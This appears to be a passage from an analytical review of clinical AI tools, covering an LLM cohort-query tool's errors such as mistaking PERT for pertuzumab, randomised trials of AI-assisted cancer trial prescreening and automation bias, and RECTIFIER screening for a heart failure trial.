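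For real requests asked separately, the full system had an average precision of 71% and an average recall of 74%. On average, 29% of the patients on a list did not belong there, and 26% of the patients who did belong were missing. These averages could come from a mixture of perfect and useless lists, which users could deal with more easily than lists that are all slightly wrong. But precision and recall must have differed considerably on at least some lists, because the average F1 was 0.68, and it would have been about 0.72 if the two scores had been about the same on every list.

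These scores measure how often the tool and its developers chose equivalent concepts, not whether the patients had the condition. Both queries used the same library, so if its type 2 diabetes concept lacks a code, both miss the same people and the score does not change. Some of the disagreement may also come from requests with more than one reasonable reading, in which case the score understates the tool's performance.

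The lowest score, 0.12, comes from a stress test in which the main agent worked alone and answered all 82 requests in a single chat. The results of every earlier search stayed in the text it had to process, which included hundreds of irrelevant concepts after a few searches like the one for "diabetes". It also ran fewer tools per request (2.1, compared with 2.9 when the requests came separately) and finished in less than half the time, which suggests that it often no longer searched properly. A user who received a quick reply would have had no reason to suspect this.

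The sub-agent largely solved the problem because each search starts afresh and passes on only a shortlist. It raised F1 to 0.73, and the vocabulary added another 0.02. Few users will ask 82 questions in one chat, but some may leave a chat open all day. The query doesn't show how cluttered the conversation has become.

Looking terms up helped on the brand-name test. The main agent alone scored 0.26, adding the sub-agent raised this to 0.51, and adding access to the vocabulary raised it to 0.85. On the real requests, asked separately, the vocabulary made no difference to F1, perhaps because few of them used a brand name that the LLM did not already know.

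### The pharmacist who asked about PERT

During the beta test, a pharmacist asked how many patients were prescribed PERT. In the NHS, PERT stands for pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy, a treatment for people whose pancreas does not produce enough digestive enzymes. ClinQueryAgent instead counted the patients taking pertuzumab, a cancer drug.

The abbreviation PERT was familiar enough to appear in the title of a national safety alert, which Fazakerley (2024) passed on in *Shortage of Pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy (PERT)*. People with cystic fibrosis, pancreatic cancer or pancreatitis may need the treatment. According to the alert, it had no clinical alternative, and supplies of Creon, one of the brands, were expected to remain limited until 2026. Integrated care boards had to plan for patients whose pharmacy could not supply them. Boyle and colleagues do not report why the pharmacist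 asked, but anyone planning for the shortage would have needed this number.

They also do not explain how the error arose. The letter-matching search is a likely cause, since "pertuzumab" begins with "pert" and "pancreatin", the name for the enzymes themselves, does not contain those letters. A search for "pert" would also match "hypertension", but that is not a drug, so an LLM searching for a drug could easily select pertuzumab.

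To notice the mistake, the pharmacist had to read the one-word name of the concept in the query and recognise it as a different medicine. Most pharmacists would know the drug. Receptionists and practice managers also used the tool, and they might not. They could even take a name beginning with "Pert" as a sign that the query matched their question.

The count would have been much less help. BBC News' *Pharmacists warn drug shortage affecting cancer patients* reports that more than 61,000 people in the UK need PERT. If they were spread evenly across a population of about 69 million, an average-sized practice in the beta test would have about nine. Hospitals give pertuzumab, so a practice's own records probably show very few patients on it. The pharmacist might have been suspicious of a count of zero but could easily have accepted two or three.

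A user with the patients' names could have opened a chart and looked for the enzymes among the prescriptions. The patients' sex was another possible clue, because pertuzumab is a breast cancer drug and nearly everyone taking it is a woman. But a user would have had to think about who should be on the list for either clue to help.

The error appears in the paper because the pharmacist rated the answer negatively. Another user who believed a similar answer would probably have left the chat unrated, or even rated it positively.

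A data analyst who wanted rates of personality disorder among people aged 15 and over reported a different failure. ClinQueryAgent failed to find the concept for that age group, wrongly treated it as missing, and gave an approximate answer. A reader could notice this by comparing the age in the query with the age in the request, but would have to remember that the request had an age limit. A missing or changed search criterion is easier to overlook than a strange drug name.

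### Opening a list is not checking it

ClinQueryAgent prompted users to rate the usefulness of each answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. It also recorded whether they had opened the link to the results.

| Rating | Chats | Chats in which the user opened the results |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 29 | 24 |
| Negative | 18 | 9 |
| None | 307 | 197 |
| All | 354 | 230 |

Boyle and colleagues take the 230 opened results, 65% of all chats, as a sign that users thought the answers might be correct. They go further in their conclusion, suggesting that most first-draft queries captured what the user wanted well enough to need no refinement. They made that claim slightly more firmly in the preprint.

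The clicks cannot support that conclusion, because users have to open the results page to get any answer. The LLM never receives patient data, so the numbers and names appear only on that page. Someone who trusts the tool completely will click, and so will someone who wants to see whether the list makes sense. The click comes before any checking and does not show whether checking followed. Clicks on drug references were similarly weak evidence in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

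The ratings also show that users do not always accept the results they open. Users opened the results in 33 of the 47 chats they rated, and nine of those 33 ratings, more than a quarter, were negative. People who rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed, so the share among all users could be quite different.

Five of the 29 positive ratings came from users who had not opened the results when they rated the answer, so these ratings are not evidence that the patient lists were right. The users may have judged the query from its logic or liked the reply, and some may have asked how to use the platform and needed no list.

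Negative ratings have a similar problem, because half of the 12 complaints the paper describes came from users who wanted something other than a query, such as help adding a new user or a human to talk to. The ratings therefore understate how well the tool handled the questions it was built for. They also don't capture wrong lists that looked right to the user.

The 307 chats without a rating are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. A practice manager who got a good list and closed the window leaves the same record as one who gave up and asked an analyst. Users may have asked no follow-up question because the first draft was right, because they could not see its mistake, or because they lost patience.

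The accuracy test is better evidence of whether first drafts were acceptable, and an F1 of 0.68 seems too low for some purposes. In one real request, a practice manager asked for patients aged 75 or older who were on at least 15 medicines and had not had a structured medication review. If the list misses a quarter of them, those patients may go without a review. The same error rate might be tolerable for a pharmacist who wants a rough idea of spending on semaglutide.

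### What readable logic can reveal

Boyle and colleagues base their design on the idea that queries are hard to write but easy to verify. In their view, showing the logic helps users because they can judge whether it matches their request instead of wondering whether to trust an LLM.

This makes mistakes in the choice of concepts easier to catch. Few clinicians can read SQL, but any clinician can read "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide" and would object if it listed type 1 diabetes or used OR instead of AND. The wrong drug in the PERT case would also have been visible in the logic. An experienced analyst could review such a line in seconds, much faster than opening a single chart.

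But the logic shows only the name of each concept. The board's concept for type 2 diabetes includes a code for a history of the disease, so it can bring in someone whose diabetes is in remission. That may suit a list of people who need regular checks but not a drug study. The logic is the same for both, and a user would have to go through the 163 codes to find the one for a history of the disease. The logic can also hide time limits. If a query shortens "Semaglutide - last 3 months" to "Semaglutide", as Boyle and colleagues do in their example, the user cannot tell that it leaves out someone whose last prescription was four months ago.

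Readable logic doesn't help analysts find patients whose records lack the expected code. The Seoul query that found only 3% of people with type 2 diabetes would also have looked sensible written out as logic. ClinQueryAgent is less exposed to this failure because it picks ready-made concepts instead of assembling codes for each question. Analysts can therefore check a concept once for everyone, but any code they overlook will be missing from every search that uses the concept.

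Some requests cannot be translated correctly into a query. Boyle and colleagues give the example of a user asking for patients who *should* be on the end-of-life register. Deciding this requires clinical judgement, and the library may not have a concept that captures it. A query could substitute a few serious diagnoses and still be easy to read, so the user would have to notice that it answers a different question.

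The claim that users need no programming skills to check a query is a reasonable description of the notation, but the evaluation did not test whether users check queries or find it easy to do so. Boyle and colleagues did not plant errors in the logic, time users as they reviewed it, or record whether they read it before opening the results.

The closest evidence comes from outside medicine. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote their queries by hand, and half used a tool based on GPT-4o that displayed its SQL and let them edit it. The tool's users were 31% faster per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few participants, the accuracy gap could be due to chance, and it shrinks from 18 points to 14 if one session in which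 the system kept timing out is excluded.

More than half of the wrong answers in both groups came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams and returned 39 authors instead of 21. They could read the faulty query on their screens. The PERT error probably had a similar cause.

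Ipeirotis and Zheng also recorded some participants thinking aloud. In both groups, sounding satisfied during a task did not reliably mean that a participant had the right answer, though only four of the tool's users had usable recordings. ClinQueryAgent's logic is easier to read than SQL, so a clinician might do better with it. But the participants had the training to check the SQL, and many still submitted wrong answers.

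Better explanations may help. *SQLucid* (2024) describes an interface that explains a query in plain language, highlights how each part relates to the request, and lets the user edit it. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that users in its 30-person study completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. They also review research that found no overall gain in speed or accuracy from interactive aids for repairing a query, so an explanation does not always make people better at finding mistakes.

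ClinQueryAgent already produces some of the text such an interface would need. When the sub-agent returns a concept, it can send the main agent an explanation of the match, for instance that semaglutide is the generic form of Ozempic. If the chat always showed that explanation beside the user's words, the pharmacist would have seen "PERT" matched to "pertuzumab" before opening any results. The display could also let users check the codes and time limit behind each concept, but it still could not show which patients the query had missed.

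## A randomised trial of research staff reviewing cancer records with AI

The evaluation of ClinQueryAgent had no comparison group, so it could not show whether users would have done better without the tool. Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor at Emory University in Atlanta, and colleagues included one in a trial of prescreening for cancer research, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. Research coordinators read the charts of people with lung or colorectal cancer and recorded the facts that decide who can join a clinical trial, sometimes with answers from a chart-screening tool and sometimes without. The results concern the review of single charts.

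Prescreening by hand is slow, and staff often get it wrong. According to the trial's interim analysis, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, 70% of cancer patients who qualify for a trial are never invited to join one.

### How the trial worked

The team used existing records with the patients' identities removed. Syfrah (2024), a website that reproduces the trial's registry record, lists 355 patients from community cancer practices. Each had at least five documents on file, the latest no more than five years old. The work ran from August 2023 to July 2024.

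The AI tool came from Mendel, a Californian start-up. It turned scanned pages into text, picked out medical facts and the relationships between them, and inferred answers using both deep learning and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules. In the interim analysis, the tool covered 13 criteria on cancer type and stage, earlier drug treatment, biomarkers and treatment response.

The tool gave the coordinators a list of the facts it had extracted and a ranking of the patients most likely to qualify, according to *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, another copy of the registry record, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg's report on the version of the results presented at a 2025 conference, adds that the tool highlighted cues to eligibility.

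Only two coordinators took part. The researchers divided the charts into blocks of 20 and randomly chose which coordinator would see the AI's answers for each block. They ran paired tests, which implies that each chart had two reviews, one with AI and one without. Comparing two reviews of the same chart keeps easy charts from favouring either method, and swapping the coordinators' roles between blocks evens out differences in skill.

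Two or three clinicians set the correct answers without knowing which reviews had used AI. A coordinator's answer counted as right only if it matched theirs exactly.

The trial's main measure, chart-level accuracy, is the share of criteria a coordinator got right on a chart, averaged over all charts. This differs from the share of patients classified correctly. An accuracy of 76% means about three of the 13 criteria were wrong on an average chart, and one wrong answer can be enough to rule a patient out of a trial. If mistakes fell at random, only about 3% of charts would have all 13 answers right. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult charts, so the true figure should be higher, but it could still be far below 76%.

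### More accurate but no faster

The researchers expected the tool to save time without making the coordinators much less accurate, and they set the acceptable loss at 5 percentage points. In the final results, which Parikh describes in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, accuracy rose by 5 points and the time saving had disappeared.

| | Interim analysis, 2024 | Conference version, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
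|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 74 | 356 | 355 |
| Accuracy with AI | 78.7% | 76.1% | 76% |
| Accuracy without AI | 76.7% | 71.5% | 71% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 63.5% | not given | lower than staff |
| Time per chart | 34.1 minutes with AI, 43.9 without (medians) | 32 minutes (median) | about 37 minutes with or without AI |

The entry for AI alone in the last column comes from *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, a statement from Winship Cancer Institute, Parikh's own institution.

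Staff with AI therefore did better than either staff or AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. The combination did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Parikh's coordinators had the chart and the AI's answers in front of them together, so they were working in the more effective of these two ways.

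A difference of five percentage points across 13 criteria is about two-thirds of an answer per chart. Winship Cancer Institute quotes Parikh's estimate that this could let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients each week and offer a trial to at least one more patient a day. The randomised trial did not measure offers or enrolment. Reviews took just as long with the tool, so the extra patients would have to come from corrected mistakes, and their number would depend on which mistakes the tool corrects. For example, correcting a wrong tumour stage does not make a patient eligible if another criterion excludes them.

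### Biomarkers improved and performance status got worse

Parikh reports the largest gain for biomarkers, such as gene mutations that make a tumour respond to a particular drug. Coordinators recorded 91% of them correctly with AI and 81% without, so the tool roughly halved their mistakes. A biomarker result usually appears in a laboratory report under a standard name, and the hard part is finding the report among hundreds of pages. Once the tool points to it, a coordinator can confirm the result quickly. This fits the idea of verification complexity, though the trial did not measure how hard each criterion was to check.

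Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg also list gains in all three parts of the standard cancer staging system: the size and reach of the original tumour (T), spread to nearby lymph nodes (N), and spread to distant organs (M). Scan and pathology reports often state these facts outright too.

The interim analysis found a clear improvement on only one criterion, response to treatment under RECIST, a set of rules for judging from scans whether tumours have grown or shrunk. With 74 charts and so many criteria, a single positive result could easily be due to chance.

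Accuracy fell for ECOG performance status, a rating of how well a patient functions. It runs from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead), and many trials accept only patients rated 0 or 1. Doctors do not always write down the number, so a coordinator may have to infer it from a remark that the patient tires easily or has stopped working. The rating can also change between visits. In such cases, an AI answer of "1" is hard to check because no single passage in the record is conclusive.

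These differences make the 5-point average a poor guide to any particular trial. The tool would clearly help with screening for a study that recruits people with a specific mutation, but it could do harm in a study where eligibility depends mainly on how fit the patients are.

### Does this show automation bias?

Parikh attributes part of the pattern to automation bias. In the areas where the AI was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff who did not.

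The coordinators without AI reviewed the same charts, so that comparison has the baseline that a test of automation bias needs. If accuracy on performance status really fell, something about having the AI's answers caused it.

One reason to doubt the fall on the performance status criterion is that it could be due to chance. If a tool had no effect on any of 13 criteria and researchers tested each one at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one apparent effect would be about 49%, treating the tests as independent. A fall on one criterion therefore needs good statistical support of its own, and Parikh describes it without a figure. The fall is still plausible, because performance status is a judgement on which a wrong suggestion would be hard to spot.

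Even a real fall could have several causes. A coordinator might accept the AI's rating without opening the notes, which is the simplest form of automation bias. Another might read the notes but let the suggested rating influence how they interpret an ambiguous remark, which is called anchoring. A third might spend so long checking the AI's other answers that they had little attention left for this one. The scoring could also contribute. Under the exact-match rule, a rating of 1 where the clinicians chose 2 is as wrong as a rating of 4, so the fall could overstate the harm done by a tool that steers people towards a neighbouring number.

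Average accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it can hide a great deal of over-reliance. In the interim figures, the AI alone got 635 of every 1,000 answers right and 365 wrong, coordinators without AI got 767 right, and coordinators with AI got 787 right. Both of the following invented cases fit those totals.

| Correct answers per 1,000 | Where the AI was right (635) | Where the AI was wrong (365) | Total |
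|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, without AI | 580 | 187 | 767 |
| Case A, with AI | 600 | 187 | 787 |
| Case B, without AI | 487 | 280 | 767 |
| Case B, with AI | 607 | 180 | 787 |

A hospital looking only at the totals would see the same 2-point gain in both cases. In case A, the tool helps a little and misleads nobody. In case B, it leads the coordinators to the right answer 120 times and away from it 100 times, so wrong suggestions make them miss more than a third of the answers in the second column that they would otherwise have got right.

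The totals show that coordinators with AI did not blindly accept its answers. At most 635 of their 787 correct answers could have come where the AI was right, so at least 152 came where it was wrong. This means they gave the right answer in at least 42% of the cases the AI got wrong. But the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues showed that people can correct a fair number of errors and still have strong automation bias.

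The researchers could probably settle much of this with the trial's own data. For the questions the AI got wrong, they could count how often the coordinator with AI gave the same wrong answer, and how often the coordinator without AI did. A much higher count with AI would be good evidence that its suggestions had misled people. Outsiders cannot do this count, because the registry record says the team will not share data on individual patients.

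The errors in this trial were the tool's own, whereas other researchers plant errors in AI output. Staff would meet the tool's own errors in practice, but these are spread unevenly across criteria, so a criterion the tool handles badly may differ from the others in many ways besides the number of wrong suggestions. Researchers who plant errors can instead show the same chart with a right answer to some people and a wrong answer to others.

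### Staff also rejected correct answers

Parikh also describes the opposite failure. In some areas, the coordinators doubted the AI when it was right, and they were less accurate with the tool than the AI was alone. He calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from comparing staff using AI with AI alone, and anyone who sometimes overrules a very accurate tool will usually score below it, whatever their reason. Suppose the AI is right on 95 of 100 biomarker results and a coordinator changes ten of its answers. Even if the coordinator fixes all five mistakes, the other five changes replace correct answers with wrong ones, and the score stays at 95. If the coordinator fixes only three, the other seven changes introduce errors and the score drops to 91. The coordinator may have had no prior belief about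 those patients and just misread a report.

Scepticism was also a reasonable response to this tool, because more than a third of its answers in the interim analysis were wrong. A coordinator who has caught it making mistakes about treatment history has some reason to doubt its answers about biomarkers, unless somebody explains that it is much better at biomarkers.

Radiologists behave similarly. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes "algorithmic aversion" in a study of chest X-rays, where readers may overrule even correct suggestions if they believe the AI is experimental. This doubt depends partly on how a hospital introduces a tool.

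Chart-level accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but in prescreening, rejecting a correct answer can do more harm than accepting a wrong one. If a coordinator dismisses a correct biomarker result and rules the patient out, nobody may look at that chart for this trial again. Wrongly keeping someone on the list wastes some staff time and perhaps disappoints the patient, but the trial's doctors will normally check eligibility before treatment begins.

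A general warning to trust the AI less might therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Telling coordinators how accurate the tool is on each criterion would be more useful, because they could then check performance status closely and be slower to overrule a biomarker result. The trial did not test this.

### Does unchanged review time mean that staff were checking?

Reviews took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the tool. Parikh interprets this to mean that staff spent less time finding information and more time carefully checking the AI's work, which he suggests may help prevent over-reliance.

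That guess is reasonable, because someone who just copied the AI's answers would have finished much sooner, so the coordinators were clearly still reading. But the total time does not show what they read. They might have done their usual review and glanced at the AI's answers at the end, or saved time on biomarkers and spent it on criteria that the tool handled poorly. A log like the one in the prescribing experiment, kept for each criterion, would show whether coordinators went to the passages behind the AI's answers.

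The interim and final results also suggest that the time saving disappeared largely because the coordinators got faster at working without AI. At the interim stage, the median review took 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 without. By the conference version, the median was 32 minutes, with no sign of a difference between the groups. Reviews with AI had hardly changed in length, while reviews without it had become about 12 minutes shorter. The published figure of 37 minutes implies a smaller change, but still mainly in the reviews without AI. That figure may be an average, which a few very long reviews would pull above the median.

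They may also have become less accurate. If the final analysis includes the 74 interim charts, accuracy on the remaining charts was about 70% without AI and 75% with it, compared with 77% and 79% earlier. Both figures fell, so the later charts may have been harder. But accuracy fell more in the reviews done without AI, which had sped up, so part of the tool's final advantage could reflect coordinators hurrying through those charts. Practice and fatigue could also have played a part, as could chance, since the interim time difference was of borderline statistical significance.

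Careful checking did not prevent the problem with performance status. Staff with AI had as much time per chart as staff without it but did worse on that criterion.

Hospitals face the trade-off that AHRQ describes, in which checking uses up the time that the tool was meant to save. Some evidence supports buying this tool to improve accuracy. But to cut staff hours, a department would have to make people review faster than they did in the trial, and it might lose the 5-point gain.

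### Two coordinators and a trial paid for by the vendor

The conference version gives a p-value below 0.001 for the gain in accuracy, so chance variation between charts is unlikely to explain it. But the calculation covers hundreds of charts and only two reviewers, so it cannot show how much other coordinators would gain. People differ widely in how readily they accept a computer's suggestion. A more trusting reviewer than these two might have lost accuracy on several criteria, and a more sceptical one might have gained nothing.

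Each coordinator also alternated between blocks of work with and without AI. They could have learned from the AI's answers where biomarker results tend to appear and used that knowledge in the next block without AI, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Habits of relying on the tool might also have carried over.

The reference answers deserve some caution too. Before the trial, the two coordinators agreed with each other 86% of the time, yet without AI they matched the clinicians on only 71% of answers. If they had agreed with each other equally often during the trial, there would have been at least 22% of answers on which both differed from the clinicians. Some of those were surely shared mistakes. Others may reflect strict scoring, or charts that two sensible people could read differently from the clinicians.

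The coordinators were reading old charts for a study, so nobody's treatment depended on their answers. That might make people careless, although knowing that researchers would grade their work, as the coordinators did, tends to have the opposite effect. Staff with a long queue of real patients could easily rely on the tool more than the coordinators did.

Mendel paid for the trial, but Winship Cancer Institute says the company had no role in its design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. Parikh's disclosure for the conference abstract, *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*, lists Mendel among the companies in which he has stock or another ownership interest. The team registered the trial in August 2024, a month after finishing it, so the registry cannot prove that they chose the main outcome in advance. The interim analysis offers some reassurance, because it named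 chart-level accuracy as the primary outcome and gave the 5-point margin while the trial was still running. The findings about performance status and over-reliance are also ones a vendor would not want.

The early publicity was more one-sided. Beaney (2024), in a trade publication, repeated Mendel's announcement that prescreening with its software was both more accurate and faster. At that point the accuracy gain was 2 points, too small to distinguish from no gain. The final analysis supported the accuracy claim but not the speed claim, yet the earlier result still circulates. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that human-AI teams in a randomised study by Guido, one of Parikh's co-authors, matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time, which fits the interim result but not the final one.

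### Pre-filled answers and ranked lists in other work

Other experiments with AI-filled answers have reported large time savings. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes TrialGPT, an LLM system that judges whether patients meet trial criteria. The system judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly, and people in a user study screened patients 42.6% faster with it. The review adds that nobody has yet shown whether such gains carry over to routine work. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports that coordinators finished simulated tasks at least 40% faster with AI-extracted answers, but they were looking up facts in trial protocols, not in patients' records.

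A review can be shorter because the tool did the searching or because the person stopped checking, so these time savings are weak evidence about automation bias. TrialGPT is also probably more accurate than Mendel's software was, although the two were tested differently. If the tool makes fewer errors, staff might check less and miss a larger share of them, as Romeo and Conti warn.

Clinical coders and cancer registrars do work similar to that of the coordinators in Parikh's trial. A registrar also reads a cancer patient's chart and records the stage, biomarkers and treatment. The trial's results are therefore a fair starting point for judging software that pre-fills those fields. However, registrars have no later eligibility check to catch a mistake, and a wrong stage may stay in the registry for years. Time savings and overall accuracy do not measure anchoring. A direct test would give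 registrars the same chart with a correct suggestion, a wrong one or none, and count how many enter the wrong value they were shown.

The tool in Parikh's trial ranked patients, but the trial's design could reveal little about how people use a whole ranked list. The coordinators had blocks of charts to review and the researchers scored each chart, so a low rank could not keep a patient from being reviewed. In a clinic, a coordinator would naturally start at the top of the ranking and might never reach the bottom. The coordinator would then miss any eligible patient the tool had placed there, and chart-level accuracy does not measure this kind of omission error.

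Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg evaluated an LLM system on 3,804 patients with advanced cancer. They report that oncologists could sign off on its list of matches in about an hour, compared with thousands of hours for a fully manual search. They do not say how many matches there were, but even 100 would leave only 36 seconds for each. Parikh's coordinators spent 37 minutes on a chart. The system's recall was 84%, so about one in six correct matches never reached the oncologists.

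## A heart failure trial that screened patients with AI before staff review

In Parikh's trial, the coordinators read every chart, regardless of the AI's answers. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, instead tested having the AI read the records first and showing staff only the patients it accepted. Staff still reviewed one chart at a time, but because the AI chose which charts they saw, the trial also provides evidence about whole patient lists.

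The tool is called RECTIFIER. It looks for people who could join COPILOT-HF, a trial of two ways to improve heart failure prescriptions remotely.

### How RECTIFIER works

COPILOT-HF has 23 entry criteria. A database query can check 10 of them from coded entries, but the other 13 depend on the notes. One of those 13 is that the patient has symptomatic heart failure. The other 12 exclude patients for reasons such as dialysis, pregnancy or severe aortic valve disease.

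*Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool answers these 13 questions. The tool searches two years of a patient's notes, an average of 120 notes, using the same method as the question-answering tools described earlier. For each question, GPT-4 receives the three passages that most closely match it, each up to about 750 words long, and answers yes or no. A "no" on heart failure or a "yes" on any exclusion criterion rules the patient out.

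GPT-4 therefore receives only a small part of each record. In early tests with shorter passages, the tool missed a note that a patient had stopped taking a drug for pulmonary hypertension and recorded the drug as current. It also missed a valve replacement and classified the patient as having severe valve disease. Either mistake could exclude an eligible patient. Longer passages worked better, but the tool can still make mistakes when it retrieves an old fact without the later note that changes it.

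Running the tool again would catch few of these errors, because its answers to each question were at least 99% consistent across five runs on the same patients.

### Accuracy before the trial

Unlu and colleagues compared RECTIFIER with trained study staff who had no clinical licence. An expert clinician set the correct answers for 1,894 patients without seeing either set of results.

| | RECTIFIER | Study staff |
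|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual criteria | 97.9% to 100% | 91.7% to 100% |
| Eligible patients accepted (recall) | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Ineligible patients rejected (specificity) | 93.9% | 83.6% |

The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because most of the exclusions are rare. Only one of 1,418 patients was pregnant or breastfeeding, so a tool that always answered "no" to that question would have been 99.9% accurate. The clearest difference was on symptomatic heart failure, where RECTIFIER scored 97.9% and staff scored 91.7%. In one case, a doctor had ruled out heart failure in a note because a blood test was normal. Staff followed the note, while RECTIFIER correctly answered that the patient had heart failure. The researchers could not tell how GPT-4 had reached that answer. A reviewer who saw the AI contradict the doctor without an explanation would have had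 little reason to believe it.

The second row is the most relevant to missed patients. The clinician judged 1,162 people eligible, so a recall of 92.3% means RECTIFIER rejected about 90 of them. Those eligible patients made up more than a fifth of everyone it rejected, because most patients in this test qualified.

These results are dated, and a current model would probably do better. They also depended on asking each question separately. When the team combined the exclusion questions into one prompt, the cost fell from 10 cents to 2 cents per patient, but recall fell to 73.7%. A hospital that made this change to save money would miss many eligible patients.

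### What happened in each arm of the trial

*JAMA* published the randomised trial in February 2025. The trial ran from March to September 2024, according to DecenTrialz's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that a database query identified 4,476 patients as possible candidates, and that the researchers randomly assigned each one to manual or AI screening.

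In the manual arm, staff read the charts and decided who was eligible. In the AI arm, RECTIFIER assessed the records, and staff then did a "short and rapid review" of the patients it had accepted to check for any remaining problems. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, a copy of the registry entry, calls this step an abbreviated final review. Patient navigators then phoned the eligible patients in both arms without knowing which method had found them.

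| | AI, then staff review | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

The percentages come from HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025), which also gives the main result, a hazard ratio of 1.78 for being found eligible. This means, roughly, that at any point in the trial the AI arm was identifying eligible patients 1.78 times as fast as the manual arm. The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79.

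Most of the gain probably came from speed, because staff in the AI arm had much less to read. Screening lasted for a set period, so some patients in the manual arm may still have been waiting for a review when screening ended. Better judgement is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the AI arm found 61% more eligible patients, while RECTIFIER's recall in the earlier test was only about 2 percentage points higher than the staff's.

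The enrolment result is less certain because it rests on 54 people. By a rough calculation from the two counts, the true ratio could be between just above 1 and about 3. The team was also testing its own tool, and three of the researchers hold equity in a company, AIwithCare.

### What the staff review could correct

Staff in the AI arm could remove patients whom RECTIFIER had wrongly accepted. The number they removed would help show how much they relied on the tool, but neither the hospital's announcement nor the registry entry includes it.

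The earlier accuracy figures give a rough estimate of how many patients staff should have removed. The percentages in the table imply about 2,240 patients in each arm. If about 1,750 of those in the AI arm were ineligible and RECTIFIER wrongly accepted 6.1% of them, as in the 2024 test, staff would have received just over 100 ineligible patients, nearly one in five of those on the list. Removing only a handful would have suggested that staff were approving the AI's choices without much checking.

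The results of the phone calls are some evidence that staff did not let through many unsuitable patients in the AI arm. Of the patients found eligible, 7.6% enrolled in the AI arm and 6.7% in the manual arm. If many in the AI arm had been unsuitable, its share should have been lower. But this evidence is weak because the numbers are small and most eligible patients in both arms did not enrol.

### A larger trial that counted how often a reviewer overruled the AI

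A trial at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston did report how many of the AI's choices a reviewer rejected. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) randomised 20,707 patients whose tumours had undergone genetic testing. AI models checked new scan reports every day for signs that a cancer was growing and that the patient would soon change treatment. In one group of 13,802 patients, whenever the models found both signs, the system emailed the patient's oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetics. It sent no emails about the other 6,905.

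For about half of the patients in the email group, a research assistant first read the record and decided whether to send the email. The assistant withheld 269 of 1,158 emails (23%). Only 46 of those resulted from false positives by the AI. Most of the others were about patients with a common obstacle to joining a trial, such as uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable tumour.

This reviewer clearly did not accept everything the AI suggested. A written list of reasons for rejection probably helped, because it gave the assistant something specific to look for in every chart. But Mazor and colleagues did not report how many unsuitable emails the assistant let through, so the 23% does not show how thorough the review was.

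The emails made no clear difference to enrolment, which was 2.20% with them and 2.03% without. Enrolment was also similar in the halves of the email group with and without a prior check of the emails, as was the share of survey replies in which oncologists said the patient was likely to change treatment or had just done so (81% with the check and 84% without).

Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, attributes the lack of effect largely to the reviewer's rejection of 23% of the emails. That explanation does not fit the results, because patients whose emails went out without review enrolled no more often. Kern also reports an AUROC of 0.91 for the model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but Mazor and colleagues report 0.85 for predicting a new treatment during the trial.

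A more plausible explanation is that finding patients was not the main obstacle. *From matching to facilitation*, a 2026 commentary on the trial, argues that better matching alone is unlikely to raise enrolment much. Many of the Dana-Farber oncologists probably already knew about the trials in their own field, and after receiving an email they still had to raise the subject with the patient. In the heart failure trial, a navigator phoned each eligible patient. A hospital that bought a tool like RECTIFIER but lacked the staff to make those calls might see little benefit.

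The AI also missed many of the moments it was meant to detect. During the trial, 3,660 scan reports preceded a plan for new treatment within 30 days, and the AI flagged only 52% of them. The research assistant saw only flagged cases, so even a perfect review could not have recovered the rest.

### The patients RECTIFIER rejected

RECTIFIER has the same problem. The trial's procedure sent staff in the AI arm only the patients it accepted. Neither account of the trial mentions anyone checking those it rejected, though the researchers may have looked at some of them separately. If RECTIFIER wrongly ruled someone out, staff would make an omission error by never opening that patient's chart.

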